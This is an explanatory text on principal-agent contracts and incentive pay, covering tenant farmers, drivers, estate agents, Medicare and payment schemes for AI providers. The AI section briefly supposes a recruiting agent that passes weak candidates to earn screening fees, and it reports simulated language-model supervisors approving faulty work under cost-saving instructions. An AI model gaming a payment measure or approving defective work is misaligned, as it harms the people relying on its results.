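The Ugandan tenants did the opposite of what the standard model of risk predicts. In the earlier choice between a risky crop and a hardy one, a tenant with constant risk aversion would plant the risky crop if his share were below 37.5% and the hardy one if it were above, because his risk premium grows with the square of his share. Burchardi and colleagues show that either response is possible in theory if people become more willing to take risks as they grow richer, and the tenants with the fixed payment did seem to take slightly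 more risk than the control group.

The researchers estimate that additional inputs explain about half of the increase in output and additional risk the other half. They calculated the contribution of inputs from measured inputs and estimates of how much each one adds to a harvest. Their estimate for risk is much rougher because they had to take the return to risk from studies of fertilizer and improved seed elsewhere in Africa.

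Tenants' household income was, if anything, higher, which suggests they didn't get these results by neglecting other work. Soil tests after two seasons showed no damage, although damage may take longer to appear.

The gain averaged 60%, but it was 69% in the first season and 27% in the second. Differences in weather could explain this, but BRAC also told tenants about their contracts three months late in the second season, when most of the work was over. Many tenants also dropped out, and the researchers assessed the plots of 228 of the original 304 in the first season and 192 in the second. The result for output still holds under pessimistic assumptions about the rest. Better-educated tenants responded more strongly, and the estimates imply that the gain might be about 40% smaller for a tenant with the schooling of an average Ugandan tenant farmer.

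The tenants gained from the larger share, but the income of their landlord, BRAC, fell from about $48 (50% of a $95 harvest) to about $38 (25% of a $151 harvest). The researchers calculate that a moderately risk-averse tenant would need an extra $45 to $55 a season under the old contract to be as well off as under the new one, so the tenants' gain was several times BRAC's loss.

### Drivers who could buy out the commission

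A taxi driver in most American cities pays a fixed fee to lease the right to drive and keeps the fares, in effect buying the project from the principal. An Uber driver works under a linear contract, paying no lease but giving the company a percentage of every fare.

In *Uber versus Taxi*, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021) offered random samples of Boston Uber drivers a lease that removed Uber's fee. Some could buy a negative fee, so that Uber would add money to each fare. Drivers who accept such an offer probably plan to work a lot, but because the offers were random, researchers can compare everyone who received one with everyone who did not.

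In their lecture slides *Uber vs. Taxi* (2017), Angrist, Caldwell and Hall calculate when a driver would break even by paying a weekly lease instead of Uber's fee, which was then 20% to 25% of fares. If the fee is t and the lease costs L, a driver who does not change his hours breaks even when his weekly fares are L/t. With a fee of 25% and a lease of $150, that is $600.

A driver whose weekly fares are below $600 may still gain from the lease, because he will want to work more once he keeps every dollar. Angrist and colleagues estimate that hours rise by about 1.2% when take-home pay per hour rises by 1%. Removing a 25% fee raises pay per hour by a third, so a driver with weekly fares of $500 would increase them to about $700. After allowing for the burden of the extra hours, the lease would be worth almost exactly the $150 he paid for it, so he would be roughly indifferent between leasing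 and paying the fee.

Drivers bought fewer leases than this reasoning suggests. Many who would have profited from an inexpensive lease turned it down. Perhaps they disliked paying in advance for fares they might not earn, or did not trust the offer. Whatever the reason, the researchers conclude that drivers gain considerably from being able to work without one. Selling the project to the agent therefore meets resistance even when the price is low and the agent would probably profit.

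The estimate of 1.2 measures how drivers respond when pay is temporarily higher. A driver with a higher rate this week can drive more now and rest next week, which he could not do if the rate were permanent. He might also move hours from a competing service, in which case Uber would gain more driving than the city as a whole. One of the researchers, Hall, worked for Uber, which gave the team an unusual opportunity to change real pay but also meant the company had a stake in the comparison with taxis.

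### Estate agents and their own homes

The share changes far more when an estate agent sells his own house. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the usual American terms in the mid-2000s. The seller paid a 6% commission, which the buyer's agent and the seller's agent split evenly. Each gave about half of his 3% to his firm, so the seller's agent kept about 1.5% of the price and bore much of the cost of marketing the house.

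Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 today, or for 3.7% more after nine and a half days. Waiting would take ten more hours of the agent's time, worth $30 an hour, and would cost the owner $50 a day in interest, taxes and upkeep. If the agent owns the house, he bears both costs and still pays the buyer's agent and his own firm.

| | Agent selling for a client | The client | Agent selling his own house |
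|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the extra $11,100 | $167 | $10,434 | $10,601 |
| Cost of waiting | $300 | $475 | $775 |
| Gain from waiting | −$133 | $9,959 | $9,826 |

A real-estate agent waits for a better price when he sells his own house, but prefers to sell today when he works for a client. He gets 1.5% of the client's sale price, so ten hours of work are worth his while only if they raise the price by more than $20,000. His client would wait if she knew about the better price, but she hired him partly because he knows the market and she doesn't, so he can tell her that $300,000 is a good offer.

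Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, tested this on about 98,000 home sales in the Chicago suburbs, including roughly 3,300 sales of agents' own homes. After adjusting for each house's recorded features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other homes and took 9.5 days longer to sell. The example above combines these two averages into a single choice that no particular seller necessarily faced. Han and Hong (2020) cite a 2005 study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern.

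Nobody assigned the houses at random, so part of the 3.7% may reflect differences that the records do not capture. Agents may buy better houses, look after them with a sale in mind, know how to present them to buyers, or find it easier to wait. But Levitt and Syverson also found larger gaps where the agent had a greater information advantage over the client, which supports the incentive explanation. Better houses would not obviously produce that pattern, but incentives could, because an agent can more easily talk a client into a low price when the client has little to check it against.

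The study therefore measures the combined effect of a small share and an uninformed client. It also compares keeping 1.5% of the price with keeping nearly all of it, so it cannot show what a slightly larger commission would do. In the example, the agent would wait if he kept more than 2.7% of the price. If waiting cost him $1,000, he would need to keep about 9%.

### Offers that people refuse

Researchers or custom set the terms in the field studies, but laboratory experiments can show which terms people choose for themselves. In *Efficient contracting and fair play in a simple principal-agent experiment* (Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein, 1999), participants played principals and agents. The principal offered the agent a share of the return plus a fixed wage, which could be negative. The agent could refuse the offer, or accept it and choose how much effort to make.

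Much of the behavior matched the theory. Many principals offered contracts that gave agents good reason to make the effort the principals wanted, and most agents chose the effort that paid them best. But agents rejected contracts they considered unfair, even though the theory predicts they would accept any offer that left them slightly better off. Their effort also depended partly on how generously the principal had treated them.

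In the example with three actions, the highest welfare is 4. A principal could offer the agent the whole reward in return for a fee of 3.9, and a purely self-interested agent who could bear the risk would accept and keep 0.1 on average. A real person might well refuse such an unequal split, which the theory leaves out, and then both would get nothing. With a fee of 2, each would expect 2, and the agent's best action would be the same. A principal who can use a fixed payment can therefore combine a fair division with a strong incentive, and most of the offers in the experiment did aim at a fair division.

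Being able to offer only a share limits a principal, but principals may still like shares. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose between sharing revenue, promising a bonus and trusting the agent. A large majority chose to share revenue, which was the most efficient of the three and also fair.

Fairness probably matters more in these games than on a farm or in a taxi, because both players know how much there is to divide and the agent can punish a greedy principal while losing little himself. In Uganda, an unexpected payment to tenants had no clear effect on output, though it could have prompted them to repay the favour with more work.

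### Language models and a promised reward

People respond to a share because they want the money, but a language model may have no comparable reason to respond, even if its instructions mention a reward. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks with checkable results, for a total of 240 runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. A system that set the agent's computing power and other resources for each task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

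Su argues that a reward gives such an agent an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or what its decision rule maximises, so a bonus that the agent can neither spend nor count towards a goal should have no effect. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect of wording, and it did not measure how effort changes as the percentage rises.

Sreenivas and Larson's test, in which they varied the share, comes closer to that. They told the language models to maximise profit, so the share could affect the models' choices. The models responded to it, though less than the formula predicts.

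### How large the response is

Under the earlier rule, the principal does best by giving the agent a share of e/(1 + e), where e is the percentage by which the reward rises when the share rises by 1%. In Uganda, a 50% increase in the tenant's share raised output by about 60%, which implies an e of about 1.15. If e were the same at every share, the landlord would do best by giving the tenant 53%, close to the half that BRAC was already giving.

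The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the confidence interval for the rise in output runs from about 21% to 97%, and the corresponding best shares run from 32% to 63%. It is safer to conclude only that a landlord would lose by moving from half of the crop to a quarter. Output would have to double for the landlord to break even, and even the top of the interval falls slightly short of that. Burchardi and colleagues note that an equal split of the crop is very common around the world. Since e must differ between crops, soils and farmers, the rule cannot explain why so many landlords settle on the same share. Custom and a sense of fairness are more likely reasons.

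For the Boston drivers, the same rule with an elasticity of 1.2 gives a share of 55%, whereas Uber's drivers kept 75% to 80%. The rule is based only on how much more an agent does for a larger share. It doesn't account for the possibility that he will leave, and a driver whose pay fell permanently to 55% of the fare could switch to a competitor or find another job.

The response is far smaller for estate agents. When they sell their own homes, their share of the price rises from 1.5% to about 95%, but the price rises by only 3.7%, so e is less than 0.01 on average over that range. This may be because estate agents have less control over the outcome than farmers or drivers, rather than less interest in money. A tenant can change the crop, the fertilizer and the area she plants, and a driver who stays at home brings in no fares. The price of a house depends mostly on the house, and an agent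 can affect only the last few per cent.

A seller who pays a percentage of the full price therefore pays mostly for value the agent did not create, which limits how much she should offer. Even if a larger commission made the agent work as hard for her as he would for himself, and raised the price by the full 3.7%, she would lose money if the total commission rose from 6% to more than about 9.4%.

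## Payment on an imperfect measure of welfare

The farmers, drivers and estate agents in these studies earned a share of a crop, a fare or a sale price, all of which are easy to count. Many principals want something that nobody can count. A school would like its teachers to prepare pupils for adult life, but to tie pay to results it has to use something like test scores. Economists call the recorded quantity that pay depends on a performance measure, and it can rise without any gain in welfare.

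Steven Kerr described the problem in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits that the classic theory could not represent this problem, because it treats measured output as everything the principal cares about. His example is division managers at the food company Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They delivered steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm.

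### Two kinds of work and one measure

According to Budde, research on how well a measure matches the principal's aims, known as its congruity, started with Feltham and Xie (1994) and continued with Baker's papers of 2000 and 2002. In a simple version of their model, the agent chooses how much to do of two activities, a₁ and a₂:

- Welfare before cost is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, written f·a for short. The numbers f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each activity is really worth.
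- The performance measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, or g·a. The numbers g₁ and g₂ are what a unit of each activity adds to the measure.
- The agent's cost is (a₁² + a₂²)/2, or |a|²/2.

The agent is risk-neutral and receives a salary plus a share α of the measure. One more unit of the first activity earns him αg₁ and costs him a₁, so he stops at a₁ = αg₁, and likewise at a₂ = αg₂ for the second. A larger share makes him do more of both but leaves their ratio at g₁/g₂, which depends only on the measure.

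Substituting these choices gives

W = α(f·g) − α²|g|²/2,

where |g|² is g₁² + g₂². Welfare is highest at

α = f·g/|g|²,

and reaches (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the principal could order the work herself, she would set a = f and welfare would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of the first best that the contract attains:

(f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows.

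Welfare falls short of the first best by half the squared distance between what the agent does, a, and what he should do, f. The principal can move him only along the line on which g lies, so the best share takes him to the point on that line closest to f.

| Angle between f and g | Fraction of the first best |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 75% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 60° | 25% |
| 90° | 0% |

Suppose a salesperson can win orders or help existing customers, and both are equally valuable, but the company records only orders. Then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The best share is 1, and the salesperson does one unit of selling and no helping, because no share rewards helping. Welfare is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is half of the first best, since one unit of each would give 2 − 1 = 1.

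A share of 1 gives the agent everything the company measures, and the company gets its money back through a fee or a lower salary. If limited liability rules out both, the company chooses a share of one half, and welfare falls to 3/8.

The length of g does not affect the outcome. If the company recorded orders in cents instead of dollars, g would be a hundred times as long, the best share would be a hundredth as large, and the agent would do the same work. Adding a second measure can improve the outcome a great deal. Suppose a customer survey responds to the two activities with weights (1, 2). Half of the order count plus half of the survey score has weights (1, 1), so paying a rate of one half on each gets the first best from a risk-neutral agent.

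### A measure that also rewards harm

A garage can do repairs that cars need and repairs that they don't, and each repair brings in 1 unit of revenue. If a needed repair adds 1 to welfare and a needless one takes 1 away, then the effects on welfare are f = (1, −1) and the effects on revenue are g = (1, 1). The vectors are at right angles, since f·g = 1 − 1 = 0, so the best share is zero.

| Share | Needed repairs | Needless repairs | Welfare before cost | Mechanic's cost | Welfare |
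|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every positive share makes the mechanic do equal amounts of good and harm, and his effort is wasted.

If needed repairs brought in twice as much as needless ones, so that g = (2, 1), the measure would be of some use. The best share would then be 20%, which yields welfare of 0.1. Above 40%, welfare is negative again and the garage would do better with no incentive. A weak incentive can therefore help when a measure is partly misleading, while a strong one does damage. With an accurate measure, welfare rose with the agent's share until the agent held the whole reward.

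### Correlation and noise

The measure that tracked welfare most closely in past data can be a poor basis for pay. Gibbons credits Baker with showing why. A division's earnings and the company's share price may be highly correlated because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But a manager who is paid on earnings can raise them by neglecting work whose benefits come later. The correlation comes from luck that affects both numbers, so it is weak evidence of what happens to one when the manager works to raise the other.

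A principal may sensibly pay on a distorted measure if the accurate one mostly reflects luck, so Gibbons's conclusion that "alignment is more important than noise" is too strong as a general rule. If the agent has risk aversion r and the measure has variance σ², the earlier method gives a best share of f·g/(|g|² + rσ²) and welfare of (f·g)²/(2(|g|² + rσ²)). A noiseless count of the salesperson's orders yields welfare of 1/2. A noisy measure that weighs both activities correctly yields 2/3 if rσ² is 1, but only 2/5 if rσ² is 3.

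The principal can also base pay on subjective judgement. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for its piece rates, bases about half of a worker's pay on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A court cannot check such an opinion, so these arrangements last only while each side values its reputation more than what it would gain by breaking its word, as Gibbons notes.

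### When tasks compete for attention

In the model above, rewarding orders leaves customer service undone but does not reduce it. Real tasks often compete for the same hours, so rewarding one can reduce the other. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the dispute over paying teachers by test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

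Suppose each additional hour a teacher spends on tested skills takes half an hour from his other teaching. He already does as much of the other teaching as he enjoys, so giving up a little of it makes him neither better nor worse off. If an hour on tested skills is worth $20 and an hour of other teaching is worth $30, an extra hour on tested skills produces a net gain of $20 − $15 = $5. That is the most the school should pay him for an extra hour's worth of test results. If the other teaching is worth $40 an hour or more, the school should pay nothing for test results, even if the tests measure the tested skills perfectly. If the two kinds of teaching made each other easier, the school should pay more than $20.

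In their most striking result, a building contractor can spend his time on meeting the finishing date, which the homeowner can measure, or on details that she can't. The job is worthless to her if he ignores the details. He is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them, so on a fixed fee he divides them as she asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour on the schedule worth more to him than an hour on the details, so he abandons the details. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if he is risk-neutral.

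This is an extreme case, because it requires an agent who does a reasonable amount of work unprompted and whose hours are perfectly interchangeable. If he would do nothing without a bonus, a fixed fee would get her nothing. But the result offers an answer to the old puzzle of why so many people work for a plain salary when theory seemed to recommend incentives nearly everywhere.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find the same pattern in fast food. Franchisees typically kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value, so he loses by running it down to raise this month's sales. A strong monthly incentive might lead a manager to run the restaurant down, because he has no stake in its future value. The comparison fits the theory but does not prove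 it, since people who buy franchises may differ from people who take salaried jobs.

A principal can sometimes change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, with two workers, she should assign the tasks that are easiest to measure to one and the rest to the other, and give strong incentive pay only to the first. She can also forbid activities that compete with the job. An employee on a fixed wage has more reason to do private business during office hours than a salesperson on commission, so an employer should restrict the fixed-wage employee's private business more tightly.

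### Harm to people outside the contract

The vector f can stand for the principal's gains or for everyone's. If the garage's owner in the repair example cares only about profit, her own f is (1, 1), the same as g, and by her standards the measure is perfect. She offers a share of 1 and recovers the money through a lower salary. The mechanic does one unit of each kind of repair, and the two of them gain 2 − 1 = 1. But each needless repair earns the garage 1 and lowers welfare by 1, so the customer loses 2. The three parties together lose 1.

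Tying an agent's pay more closely to an imperfect measure of welfare gives the agent more reason to inflate the measure. A mechanic on a flat wage has no reason to invent faults. Sears instead paid the mechanics in its car repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into unnecessary work. Sears dropped the plan in 1992 as California officials prepared to close its repair business across the state. At Dun & Bradstreet, salespeople earned commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription to the firm's credit reports than the year before. Customers accused them of overstating past usage to sell bigger subscriptions, and by 1989 the firm faced lawsuits for millions of dollars.

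In both cases the harm eventually reached the principal through regulators and courts. Harm may not reach the principal if it is spread thinly or falls on people who never learn of it. Somebody then has to charge the principal or the agent for the harm, which requires measuring it too.

### A share of Medicare's savings

The US Medicare Shared Savings Program, which began in 2012, pays groups of doctors and hospitals a share of what they save Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. Nobody can observe the saving of these groups, called accountable care organisations, directly. The programme therefore calculates it by subtracting actual spending on their patients from a benchmark, an estimate of what those patients would otherwise have cost.

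An organisation at the entry levels can receive up to 40% of the saving and owes nothing if spending exceeds the benchmark. Higher levels offer up to 50% or 75%, but the organisation must also repay part of any excess. To qualify for the full share, it has to meet a quality standard, and the saving usually has to reach a minimum so that Medicare does not pay for savings that occurred by chance.

Dropping a useless scan raises both the measured saving and welfare. But a provider can also raise the measured saving without raising welfare, by skipping a useful scan, recording patients as sicker than they are (which raises the benchmark), or losing its most expensive patients to another provider. The quality standard limits some of this, but only for the kinds of care it covers.

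The agency that runs Medicare reported that, for 2024, the organisations received about $4.1 billion and Medicare kept roughly $2.5 billion after paying them. These sums are savings relative to the benchmarks, not relative to what the same patients would have cost without the programme.

Independent researchers have tried to estimate that by comparing the organisations' patients with similar patients of other local providers. McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, found that organisations run by physician groups saved Medicare a net $256 million in 2015, whereas bonuses offset the savings of those that included hospitals. Hospitals have a weaker reason to save because they often lose revenue when they prevent an admission. Measured against its benchmarks, the programme as a whole lost money that year, so the official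 method can understate savings as well as overstate them.

Markovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit*, were more sceptical. High-cost clinicians tended to leave the programme, which lowers average spending among those who remain even if care doesn't change. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear savings. The two studies differ on how much of the change in spending came from changes in care and how much from changes in which doctors took part, and official totals don't separate the two.

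Resetting the benchmark can also weaken the incentive to keep spending low, which economists call a ratchet effect. Suppose an organisation cuts its annual spending by $1 million, receives half the saving, and bears $400,000 a year in staff costs and lost revenue. It gains $100,000 a year. After five years, Medicare calculates a new benchmark from the organisation's recent, lower spending. The measured saving and the payment disappear, but the $400,000 annual cost continues. The organisation would now do better to let spending rise again, which would also raise its next benchmark.

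When a provider's benchmark is based on its own past spending, any savings it makes lower its later benchmarks. Medicare has softened this ratchet by mixing regional spending into the benchmark and, more recently, by giving credit for earlier savings. But with regional spending included, a provider that was always cheaper than its region can collect a payment without changing anything, so the programme attracts providers of that kind.

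### California's dispute over light bulbs

California also had to choose whether to base payment on a forecast or a check. In 2007 its Public Utilities Commission began offering energy companies a share of the net benefits of their efficiency programmes, such as subsidies for efficient light bulbs. Net benefits were the value of the energy supply that the programmes made unnecessary, minus their cost. A company received 9% of net benefits if it reached 85% of its savings targets and 12% if it reached all of them, and paid penalties if it fell below 65%.

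The commission could count subsidised bulbs, but had to estimate how much electricity each one saved. Suppose it assumed a net benefit of $10 a bulb. A million bulbs would then have an estimated benefit of $10 million and earn the company $1.2 million at the higher rate. If four in ten buyers would have bought the bulb anyway or left it in a drawer, the real benefit might be closer to $6 million.

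The forecast is a distorted basis for payment because the company earns the same for a bulb in a drawer as for one in a lamp. Payment on verified savings gives the company a reason to find customers who would not otherwise have bought a bulb. But the verified figure is noisy because it also depends on things the company cannot control, such as how long people leave their lights on and what later surveys find.

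The thresholds intensified the argument, because a small revision to the assumed savings could decide whether a company earned anything. With net benefits of $1 billion, a company just below 85% of its targets would earn nothing and one just above would earn $90 million. The commission's evaluators found much smaller savings for 2006 to 2008 than the companies had reported. The companies replied that they had planned around assumptions the commission had approved. Consumer advocates objected to rewarding savings that had not occurred. In 2010 the commission set the final payment using the original assumptions, which brought the total for the three years to about $210 million.

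A replacement scheme in 2013 fixed the assumed savings in advance for well-understood products and checked the savings from other products afterwards. This is a sensible compromise because it spends money on verification where the forecast is most likely to be wrong.

### Paying AI providers by outcome

The number of tokens is a poorly aligned measure of an AI provider's work, because billing by the token rewards long answers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that subscriptions, the other common arrangement, can encourage the provider to save money by lowering quality. They recommend paying for results instead.

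Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's evidence that providers act on these incentives is weaker than their theory. They cite a decline in how well Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, handled complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator attributed the decline to changes that set the model's default effort to a medium level and let it decide how long to think. The changes saved the provider money, but they made answers faster too, which many customers may have wanted. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also expect token billing to survive if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few firms dominate, only large customers may be able to negotiate payment by outcome.

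A company that pays for outcomes still has to choose which outcomes to pay for. Amazon's 2026 guidance suggests that a company using AI to recruit staff could pay one fee for each successfully screened candidate and another for each hire. An agent that earned only the screening fee would gain by passing weak candidates.

Employers can make the same mistake with their own staff. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, mention reports of firms that rank employees by token use. They simulated the consequences with one language model playing an employee and another doing the work. In one condition the employee's instructions were to keep the interaction going, and in the other to get a correct result cheaply. These are the results for repairing real software bugs:

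| Employee's instructions | Tokens per task | Solved, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use many tokens | 21,100 | 48.8% | 62.2% | 43.9% | 39.8% |
| Correct result at low cost | 9,400 | 48.2% | 66.7% | 48.9% | 25.0% |

The thrifty employees used less than half as many tokens and solved about as many tasks overall, but they did much worse on the hard ones. In one case, a thrifty employee approved a faulty repair after 4,456 tokens. Its talkative counterpart also started with a faulty repair, but it asked whether older code would still work and got a correct version, using 30,901 tokens in all.

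The experiment tests instructions more than incentives. When the prompts stated only the objective, without the rules about continuing or stopping, both groups solved 37.5% of the tasks and used nearly the same number of tokens (183,000 and 175,000).

### A contract with bonuses and fines

Xu and colleagues also propose OutcomeShare, a contract between an AI provider, a firm and the employee who supervises the AI. The provider and the employee each receive a share of the value of correct work. The employee also pays a fine if an audit finds that he approved defective work.

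The fine is meant to make him account for harm to others. If a defect costs them $100 and audits catch one defect in ten, a fine of $1,000 makes his expected penalty $100. He then checks his work as carefully as is best for everyone, provided he is risk-neutral, can pay the fine, and earns nothing else that depends on how carefully he checks.

Xu and colleagues calculated weekly accounts for a version that gives 10% of the value to the provider and 40% to the employee on top of a $2,400 salary:

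| Instructions and payment | Correct deliveries | Defective deliveries | Provider | Firm | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tokens, token billing | 9.8 | 15.6 | $2 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Low cost, token billing | 38.3 | 61.3 | $3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
| Low cost, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $535 | $275 | $3,443 |

All three parties do better under OutcomeShare than in the first row, but no one actually paid anyone. The researchers took work the models had already produced and calculated which pieces a self-interested employee would submit. They assumed that he could tell good work from bad with 80% accuracy, that a defect costs as much as correct work is worth, and that the work is worth $240 for each hour a person would need to do it. The provider's figure excludes its computing costs.

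The firm makes a profit only if the work is worth at least about $215 an hour, and even at $240 the 95% interval runs from a loss of $1,176 to a profit of $2,161. Xu and colleagues also picked this division of the value because it gave the firm the highest profit of the four they tried. About 38% of the work was correct under either set of instructions, so the thrifty employees' larger output comes from the assumption that cheaper attempts let them make four times as many.

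The contract also makes the employee too cautious, because he gets 40% of the value of a correct delivery but expects to pay for 100% of the damage from a defective one. If q is the chance that a piece of work is correct, he submits it only when 0.4q is at least 1 − q, which means that q must be at least 71%. A delivery is worthwhile for the three parties together whenever q is above 50%, so he withholds worthwhile work when q is between 50% and 71%.

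By Xu and colleagues' figures, a 50% cut-off would raise the total of the three accounts from $4,253 to $4,519, with the employee delivering 27.3 correct pieces and 8.0 defective ones. He would choose that cut-off if his expected fine were 40% of the damage. With a salary of $1,650 and the same shares of value, he would make about $3,460, the firm $310 and the provider $750, so each would be better off than under OutcomeShare. The calculation treats his accuracy as fixed, but a smaller fine would also give him less reason to check carefully.

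Prompts that mentioned a fine made the simulated employees stricter. Defective deliveries fell from 15.5% of tasks to 2.9%, and approvals fell from 52% to 15%. Those prompts also told the employees to verify the work, so the results don't show that the penalty alone caused the change.

### Paying for a closer look

The cost of better measurement can use up everything the contract gains. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. Good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, but she can tell it from bad work only through an inspection that costs 1. She pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the agent, so she gains nothing.

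Their solution is to start with a cheap check and pay for the expensive one only when the first result warrants it. They tested this on recorded answers that three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o, gave to 805 questions. The provider secretly chooses the model. The customer can see for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and can pay to have a human compare it with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. They assume that an answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to her.

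Under the best contract, the customer inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that wins a comparison and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider then chooses GPT-4o, the most expensive model, and the customer gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt. Length helps indicate which model was used here because GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o.

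This is far from a fixed share of value, since a long answer that would have won earns the provider only three cents. It also depends on the provider having only three choices. A real provider could tell the cheaper model to write briefly, and an answer's length would then be much weaker evidence of which model wrote it.

In a second test, on software repairs, the cheap check used two tasks and the expensive check used eight more. When testing cost little, the best contract required the eight extra tasks after two successes. As the cost rose, it required them after two failures instead, and eventually not at all.

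The customer could also inspect at random. In the example where inspection used up the whole gain, she could inspect one time in a hundred and pay 100 whenever she found good work. The agent would still expect to receive 1, but inspections would cost her only 0.01 on average, leaving her 0.99. She could bring her gain as close to 1 as she liked by inspecting less often and paying more when she found good work.

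Saig and colleagues regard such contracts as impractical, because no customer has an unlimited budget and even a slightly cautious agent would refuse. They consider two restrictions that rule these contracts out. Under the first, the customer cannot commit in advance to how often she will inspect, so she must be willing to inspect when the time comes. Under the second, an inspection can lower the agent's pay but never raise it, as when a closer look at a program reveals a security flaw.

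## What a fixed share gives up against the best contract

A principal who can measure results perfectly and knows every action open to the agent can often do better than a fixed share. Dütting and colleagues give an example with two actions in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*. One action costs the agent nothing and yields a result worth 1, and the other costs 4/3 and yields a result worth 3. If the principal pays 4/3 for the result worth 3 and nothing for the result worth 1, the agent breaks even either way and takes the better action. The principal then keeps 3 − 4/3 = 5/3, which is the first best.

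With a fixed share, the agent switches to the better action once his share reaches (4/3)/(3 − 1) = 2/3. He then receives 2 and she keeps 1, no more than she would get by paying him nothing. The share is expensive because it would also pay him 2/3 for the result worth 1, which he can produce for free, so she has to compensate him for giving up that payment. If she paid him 2/3 of only the amount above 1, he would receive 4/3 and she would again keep 5/3.

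### How to find the best contract

In the earlier example with three actions, the result is worth 0, 1 or 7, and the best share earns the principal 3. To find the cheapest way of getting action 3, let u be the payment for a result worth 1 and t the payment for a result worth 7. The agent prefers action 3 to action 2 if

u/6 + 5t/6 − 2 ≥ u/2 + t/2 − 1, which simplifies to t ≥ 3 + u.

If the principal paid anything for a result worth 1, she would also have to pay more for a result worth 7, so she sets u = 0 and t = 3. The agent receives 2.5 on average, and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The cheapest contract for action 2 would leave her with only 3, so she pays for action 3.

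This is a small case of the linear program that Grossman and Hart's method solves for each action. The program has one inequality for every other action the agent might prefer. If there are n actions, the principal never needs to pay for more than n − 1 of the results.

The best contract bases pay on what each result indicates about the agent's action, and the most valuable result may indicate the wrong action. In the earlier example with six results, the best contract paid less for a result worth 5.1 than for one worth 5, and nothing for one worth 5.2. The principal wants the third of four actions. The fourth costs the agent 0.2 more and adds only 0.1 to the expected reward. A result of 5.2 occurs only under the fourth action, so paying for it would encourage the agent to choose that action. A result of 5.1 is also more likely under the fourth action than under the third, while a result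 of 5 is equally likely under both.

The principal keeps about 2.95 under this contract. With a fixed share, she would have to give the agent 67% before he took any costly action, and she would then keep only 1.63. Her best fixed share is zero, which leaves her 2.01 from the action that costs him nothing.

The principal needs the probability of every result under every action to write the best contract, and small errors in those probabilities can change the payments. She can choose a fixed share knowing only each action's cost and expected reward. A fixed share also gives up nothing if a project can only succeed or fail and failure is worth nothing, because any payment for success is then a share of what success is worth.

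### The most a share can lose

Dütting and colleagues prove that if the agent has n actions, the best fixed share earns the principal at least 1/n of what the best contract would. The proof uses the switching shares.

Number the actions he takes, as his share rises from 0 to 1, from 1 to N. Let α_i be the share at which he switches to action i. He is equally well off there with action i and the action before it, so the principal's payoff is

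(1 − α_i)R_i = W_i − (α_i R_i − c_i) = W_i − (α_i R_(i−1) − c_(i−1)).

The last bracket is what the agent would earn from the earlier action at a share of α_i. It cannot exceed W_(i−1), which is what he would earn from that action if he kept the whole reward. Therefore

(1 − α_i)R_i ≥ W_i − W_(i−1).

At a share of 0 the principal keeps R₁, which is at least W₁. Adding all N inequalities shows that her payoffs at the switching shares total at least W_N, the welfare of the last action, which is the first best. The largest of these N payoffs is at least their average, so her best share earns her at least 1/N of the first best. No contract can earn her more than the first best, because the agent has to recover his cost.

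In the example with three actions, welfare rises by 0, then 3, then 1, for a total of 4. The principal's payoffs at the shares where the agent switches actions are 0, 3 and 3. The proof guarantees her at least a third of the total welfare, and she gets three quarters of it.

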